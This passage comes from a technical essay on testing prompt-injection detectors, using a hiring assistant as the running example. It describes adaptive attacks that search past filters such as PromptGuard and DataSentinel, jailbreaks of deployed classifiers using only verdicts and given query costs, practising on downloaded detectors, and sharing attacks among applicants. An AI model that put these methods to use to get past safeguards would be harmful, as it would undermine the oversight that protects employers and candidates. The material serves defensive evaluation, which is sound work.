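| Malicious encoded prompts flagged | 23.3% | 96.0% |
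| Harmless encoded prompts flagged | 8.0% | 90.7% |

The classifier had learned to treat encoded text as an attack. The first test missed this because its benign half contained no encoded text. A developer could make the same mistake by adding encoded attacks to the hiring assistant's training data and checking for false alarms only on ordinary résumés. The detector would look much better, then flag programmers whose portfolio pages contain encoded data. Adding harmless texts in the same form as the attacks should help, as it did for Sangfor, but the developer has to test the detector on real examples that the training process did not produce.

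Adding examples of one attack can also reduce detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts that MTK uses for comparison with prompts in the form of one jailbreak family, then reset the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. With Llama-3 as the guarded model, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. The effect may be smaller for an ordinary trained classifier, since MTK instead compares prompts with a reference set. These results are still a reason to retest every family after adding examples of one.

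### A test protocol

A developer could test the hiring assistant's text classifier as follows. The sample sizes are judgements, apart from those that follow from the statistics.

1. **Seal a later test set.** Choose a cut-off date, collect résumés, emails and confirmed attacks from after it, and keep them away from everyone who trains the detector or writes attacks. Use no language model whose training data extends past that date to generate the training attacks.
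2. **Keep relatives together.** Put every paraphrase, translation and variant of a text on the same side of each split. Search the training data, including that of any bought detector, for text from the tests.
3. **Collect two sets of harmless documents.** The first is a random sample of at least 3,000 recent documents from the application itself. If the detector flags none of them, its false alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. The second contains a few hundred real documents that resemble attacks, such as résumés from security engineers and lawyers and portfolio pages with code. Report the two separately, because the second says nothing about the overall rate.
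4. **Train with and without the anticipated attacks.** Keep everything else the same, so that the difference between the two detectors measures what the anticipated attacks add. Train each version at least three times from different random starting points. In the DeBERTa experiment, accuracy varied by about three percentage points between runs, and by ten for some smaller models.
5. **Leave things out.** Retrain both versions without one strategy, then without one generator, then without one source, and test them each time on what was missing. Include strategies that change the look of the text as well as its argument.
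6. **Set the threshold on other documents.** Decide how many alarms a week the recruiters can check, and find the threshold that gives this number on a separate sample of recent documents. Choose it for each version before looking at the test results, so that both have the same allowance of false alarms.
7. **Report counts for each strategy.** An average can hide a strategy that the detector never catches. If it catches 40 of 50 attacks, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%. For false alarms, give the number for each occupation and type of document, and the share of tasks they interrupt, which is the cost to ordinary users that D-SEC also counts.
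8. **Fix the rule for release in advance.** The developer might require the version with anticipated attacks to catch more of the left-out attacks, lose no more than a few points on any known strategy, and raise no more false alarms on either set of harmless documents. Only a version that passes goes on to the sealed test set and to attackers who can respond to it. Once the developer has used the sealed set to change the detector, it becomes training data, and the next version needs a newer one.

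## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Every step of that protocol except the last tests the detector only on attacks written without regard to it. *PIDS-Bench* also explicitly assumes an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector and never changes an input in response. But an attacker trying to steal other candidates' files would change something after each failure and try again.

### A game between detector and attacker

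Suppose that the attacker always finds the best reply to whatever detector the defender chooses. The defender should then pick the detector that loses least to that reply:

min over *D* of [ *c* · *f*(*D*) + *h* · max over *a* in *A* of *m*(*D*, *a*) ].

- *D* is the detector and *f*(*D*) is its false alarm rate.
- *A* is the set of texts that the attacker could submit and that would work on the model.
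- *m*(*D*, *a*) is 1 if the detector misses attack *a* and 0 if it flags it.
- *c* and *h* set the weight of false alarms and of misses.

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who searches for a text that gets past the detector. The outer minimum represents the defender, who trains the detector knowing that this search will follow. Ordinary training replaces the maximum with an average over a fixed list of attacks. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, a detector that misses one phrasing in a hundred has an average loss of 0.01 but a maximum loss of 1.

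Taken literally, the expression is too strict to be useful, because every real detector misses at least one attack and so gets the same worst score. Researchers therefore replace *m* with a graded score and restrict *A* to the attacks that someone could find with a given amount of access, time and money. Much of the disagreement about detectors is about the size of that smaller set.

Researchers have studied adaptive attackers longest in image classification, where the attacker alters a picture slightly so that the model mislabels it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on a fixed set of altered pictures failed quickly once attackers adapted. It also reports that models became meaningfully more robust only when training searched for new alterations against the current model at every stage, and then only against the kind of alteration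 it had searched for.

The inner search is much easier for pictures than for text. A pixel's value is a number, so calculus can show which small change will hurt the model most. Words have no in-between values, and changing one can shift the model's behaviour a lot or not at all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. According to Nasr and colleagues' figures, one well-known method that estimates gradients for text uses about 256,000 queries to tune a string of that length, and they still call such methods unreliable. A detector trained against a weak search may therefore look strong only because the search was poor.

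### DataSentinel

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a prompt injection detector by playing this game. The detector builds on an older method called known-answer detection. It tells a separate LLM to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the document that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, the LLM has probably followed instructions in the document instead, so the detector flags the document.

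An ordinary LLM is not ideal for this job, because it may resist an injection that would work on the application. Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore trained the detecting LLM to be easier to hijack, while an automated attacker looked for injections that would hijack the application but leave the key in place. The training problem is

min over *g* of [ average of max over *x* of ( −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*x*)) − *α*ℓ(*y*, *M*(*x*)) ) + *β* · average of ℓ(*k*, *g*(*x*₀)) ].

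Here *g* is the detecting LLM, *M* is the application's model, *k* is the key and *y* is the answer the attacker wants. The loss ℓ(*k*, *g*(*x*)) is small when *g* repeats the key after reading document *x*. The inner search looks for a document that makes both losses small, so that *g* repeats the key and *M* gives the attacker's answer. The outer step changes *g* so that it fails to repeat the key on those documents but still repeats it on clean ones, *x*₀. The weights *α* and *β* were both 1.

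Solving this exactly would require a separate search for every pair of legitimate and injected tasks. Instead, the researchers used only one injected task in each round and searched for a single connecting string to place before it in every document. Three rounds, each with ten steps of search and 500 steps of training, took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost about $0.90.

The original tests covered seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. The detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean texts on one task and none on the others, and it missed at most 7% of any group of existing attacks. Against three attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, it did much better than a version trained without the inner search, which is direct evidence that the game improves the detector.

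Training against an adapting attacker helped an ordinary classifier less. Liu, Jia and colleagues trained one to label texts as clean or contaminated, with and without the attacker. Averaged over the tasks, including the attacker cut false alarms from 72% to 53% and misses from 34% to 29%, but both versions made too many errors to be useful in practice. Most commercial detectors are classifiers of this general type, though usually trained on far more than the 1,000 examples used here.

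In its developers' own tests, DataSentinel missed at most 6% of adaptive attacks in most settings, but 87% when the attacker wanted the same kind of task as the user, with a different answer. Such an attack needs no new instruction, so nothing hijacks the detecting LLM. A dishonest job applicant is in this position, because they want the hiring assistant to do its normal task of scoring but give a higher score. DataSentinel's low false alarm rate also did not hold in hiring, as the hireEZ résumés showed.

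### Twelve defences under attack

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the defences added wording to the model's prompt, and three trained the model to resist attacks. The other six were detectors. Four of these were filters that classify text, and the other two were DataSentinel and MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether outside text is causing its actions.

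The researchers attacked the filters with an automated search that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and revise injections. The search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try, and could make up to 800 tries for each of 80 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, but did not know which defence, if any, they faced.

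These are the results of the automated search with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model:

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

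The search found attacks that got past three of the four filters in at least 90% of scenarios. It succeeded less often against PIGuard, but an agent protected by PIGuard completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. Some of PIGuard's resistance may therefore come from flagging a lot of text, whether or not it is malicious. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would be as resistant if its threshold were set to keep false alarms at a tolerable level.

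The median number of tries is as important as the success rate. The filters raised the median from 13 tries to between 21 and 46, a real but small increase in the attacker's work. Half the successful attacks on each filter took fewer than 50 tries, so the budget of 800 was rarely decisive.

A stronger model behind the filter changed the picture somewhat. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. PromptGuard made no difference, and Protect AI's figure was slightly higher than with no filter at all. (The researchers excluded some tasks for Protect AI, so that comparison is loose.)

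A different method, which trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, defeated DataSentinel. The attacking model received a description of the defence and scores computed from the probabilities in both LLMs. On two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, it bypassed the detector in every case and made the application do the wrong task about as accurately as an undefended one would. These were different tasks, so the gap DataSentinel's makers had already found does not explain the failure. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also reports an adaptive attack that DataSentinel always missed. The most likely explanation is the one from image classification, that training made DataSentinel robust to the attacks its training search could find, and a better search found others.

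People did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because it matches one run of the search against possibly hundreds of contestants. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge guarded by PromptGuard, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model.

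This is strong evidence that a classifier trained on a fixed collection of attacks will not stop an attacker who can see its score and try a few dozen times. It is weaker evidence about classifiers trained on attacks found by a good search, because none of the four filters is known to have been trained that way. It also doesn't show how much computing power an attacker needs, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken and deliberately gave the attacker plenty.

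### A better attacker in the training loop

If DataSentinel failed because its inner search was weak, a stronger search should produce a stronger defence. Cao and colleagues trained a detector against an attacker that learns, and an outside attack program rarely beat it, which supports this explanation.

The largest attempt hardens a model instead of training a detector. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for valid attacks that worked, and rewarded the models it attacked for resisting while still finishing the user's task. In smaller experiments, models trained this way resisted new attacks better than models trained against an attacker that did not learn.

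When the attacker trained against only one model, it tended to repeat a few strategies, as He and colleagues found with other search programs. Training against several models with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. A developer might likewise get more varied attacks by running the search against several detectors at once, although Wallace and colleagues did not test this.

OpenAI used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts then succeeded in scenarios kept out of training. The model resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in other held-out groups. The same attacker produced the training attacks and much of the test, so an outsider with a different method might succeed more often, as happened with DataSentinel.

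A hardened model can still be far from safe against an adaptive attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 AI agents search together for injections, with all defences outside the Gemini models switched off. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, the attack succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. A test that allows few tries can therefore make a model look safer than it is. However, these figures may overstate the danger, because the goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which a model has less reason to refuse than theft.

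### First tries and repeated tries

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026), a paper by the organisers of the AgentBeats Security Arena, measured the effect of repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 tries and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each time. There was no separate detector, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

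| Tries allowed | Attacks that had succeeded (of 945) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% |

Across the three defender models, attackers succeeded on the first try between 0% and 1% of the time, and within 15 tries between 7.9% and 16.8% of the time. The success rate was still rising at the 15-try limit. Testing with only one try would have revealed almost none of this weakness in any of the models.

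Luck alone does not explain the increase. If every try had the same 0.3% chance and the attacker learned nothing, 15 tries would succeed about 4.7% of the time, though this estimate is rough because it rests on three successes. A separate experiment on three scenarios tested learning more directly. Attackers who could see their earlier tries and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same number of tries but no memory won none.

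The defender can use memory too. In another experiment, attackers succeeded in 57% of battles against a defender with no memory of earlier attempts and in 31% against one with such a memory. Attackers whose instructions took the defender's memory into account succeeded in 15%. These experiments used only a few scenarios, but they suggest that an application loses some useful evidence if it treats every message as the first.

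### What the attacker can find out

Real attackers often know much less than these researchers did. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that many security systems give the attacker no verdict. The maker of a malicious program may learn that a detector caught it only because the program stops reporting back. A job applicant who hides text in an application learns even less, since a rejection looks the same whether the assistant ignored the text, the detector flagged it, or another candidate was better.

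Keeping information from attackers seems to help a little and costs almost nothing, but it would not turn a weak defence into a strong one. When MELON guarded an open-weight model, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of how the defence worked and in 95% with full knowledge. Kurakin and colleagues found that the share of scenarios in which a model resisted rose by 2 to 12 percentage points when its reasoning was hidden from a mid-strength attacker.

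A determined attacker can defeat a detector that hides its score but still reveals whether it flagged each query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an automated attack that used only this verdict to defeat two of the strongest deployed safeguards. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against the input classifier for GPT-5. The resulting jailbreaks also worked on questions not used in the search.

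Those prices don't include the months of research behind the method. The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans, and Davies and colleagues note that repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

An attacker may also practise on a copy or imitation of the detector before attacking the real system. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector can all be downloaded, so anyone can practise on them in private. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* notes that even when no copy is available, an attacker can send harmless queries, train an imitation on the answers and attack that instead. Developers who train a detector on the attacks they anticipate get one that is harder to copy than a public detector, which is a modest argument for doing so.

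### What each failed try costs

A flagged try can set an attacker back much more than one that passes unnoticed, a difference that a simple count of tries ignores. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that flagged queries are the real limit on an attacker, because they can lead to slower service or a suspended account. Existing attacks produced so many flags that they would probably have failed against a system with such penalties. The paper's new attacks produced 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, in some cases by making many more queries overall.

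*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes a way to put a price on this. The system looks for signs of a search in each account's history and closes the account when it finds them, so the attacker's cost is the number of detections times the price of a new account. Combining this with the price of queries gives

cost = *nq* + (*rn*/*b*)*s*,

where *n* is the number of queries, *q* the price of each, *r* the share that the detector flags, *b* the number of flags that triggers a ban, and *s* the price of a new account.

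Suppose the detector flags half of the 660,000 queries that cost $330, every 100 flags bring a ban, and a new account costs $5. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which would cost $16,500, or 50 times the price of the queries. If the attacker could reduce the flags by a factor of 7.3, the accounts would still cost about $2,260. The three assumptions are invented, but the calculation shows why bans can add more to an attacker's costs than a better classifier can, and why Davies and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each one.

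Defenders have made attacks take longer in practice. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. His institute still broke every system it tested. Seven hours would put off a bored teenager or a job applicant, but probably not someone stealing data for profit.

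Bans work less well against indirect injection, because the attacker may have no account to lose. For example, anyone can email a résumé under a new name. The employer could verify applicants' identities, limit how often each person applies, and look for many slightly different versions of one document. None of these measures can detect an attacker who practices on a private copy of the detector. The 2019 paper acknowledges that its own method has this limit.

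### Do detectors at least stop opportunists?

Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers, an argument many defenders rely on. It fits the evidence from the web, where most injections are copies of a few templates, but their results support it only in part. The fixed attack in their table is one an opportunist might copy, and it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of scenarios with no filter, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard. PIGuard stopped it completely but left many tasks unfinished.

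That was only one template, and a different one might have fared worse. Still, developers should test whether a detector stops copied attacks rather than assume it does. Training on anticipated attacks is most likely to work against opportunists, because they do not adapt and the detector only has to recognise close variants of what they copy. The rapid-response experiments showed that detectors can recognise such variants.

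### Shared attacks and cheap search

Thousands of attackers can copy the result of a search that one person paid for, but the argument from cost depends on each attacker paying for their own. If a résumé-writing service spent the $16,500 and sold the result at cost to 1,000 applicants, each would pay $16.50. The applicants would need no skill, and limits on the number of tries would not affect them because each would submit only one résumé.

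Shared attacks work best against the system they were designed for. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks and found that they worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. The 12% is an average, and the rate varied widely depending on which model the attacks were found against. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 72% of trials, while those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 5%. Employers who all use the same hiring product are therefore more exposed to shared attacks than employers who use different ones.

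Attackers can share strategies as well as finished texts. Kurakin and colleagues gave their strongest attacker an empty list of strategies and let it attack Gemini 3.8 Flash in one scenario after another. With the list left empty, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 tries. When it could record what had worked and reuse the ideas later, it succeeded in 95%. (Sharing has a cost for attackers too, since a widely used attack is more likely to reach a defender who can train on it.)

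Better AI also makes the search for attacks more effective. In the same study, attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 18% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of the same model and in 69% when it was Gemini 4 Argon. People's advantage over automated search, which was clear in 2025, has also shrunk or disappeared. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios from a public competition than the human contestants had, although they add that people may still come up with kinds of attack that it would miss.

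An attacker limited to a few tries can still fail in most scenarios. In one test, Kurakin and colleagues used an attacker built on an open-weight model against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's external defences switched on. The attacker succeeded within 25 tries in 6 of 80 scenarios. The researchers do not report the result without those defences, so it is unclear how much the defences contributed.

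The surest way to make an attacker's search harder is to reduce the number of attacks that can succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine applications with different defences. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model. A check in ordinary code that searched each answer for the secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. Developers could specify exactly what that check should look for, as they can with a rule that limits where the hiring assistant can send email.

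### Testing against an attacker who adapts

The developer of the hiring assistant should run two adaptive tests, because an applicant has much less access to the system than someone who has stolen a copy of it. In the first, red-teamers submit résumés and learn only what a real applicant would, such as whether they get an interview invitation. In the second, they get a private copy of the whole system, see every verdict and score, and can use a strong model to search for attacks. Both tests should use human attackers as well as automated ones.

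For each test, the red-teamers should report the share of attacks that succeed after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, the number of flags along the way, and the hours and money spent. The detector has to keep the threshold it would have in use. The red-teamers should also try any attack they find on other résumés and vacancies, because a reusable attack is worth far more to a seller than one that works once.

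The developer should repeat both tests with the version of the detector trained without anticipated attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared filters with no filter, so their results do not show how many more tries an attacker needs because of such training. If the private-copy attack takes 40 tries against one version and 50 against the other, the training has done little to stop a thief, even if it helps the detector catch many more copied résumés.
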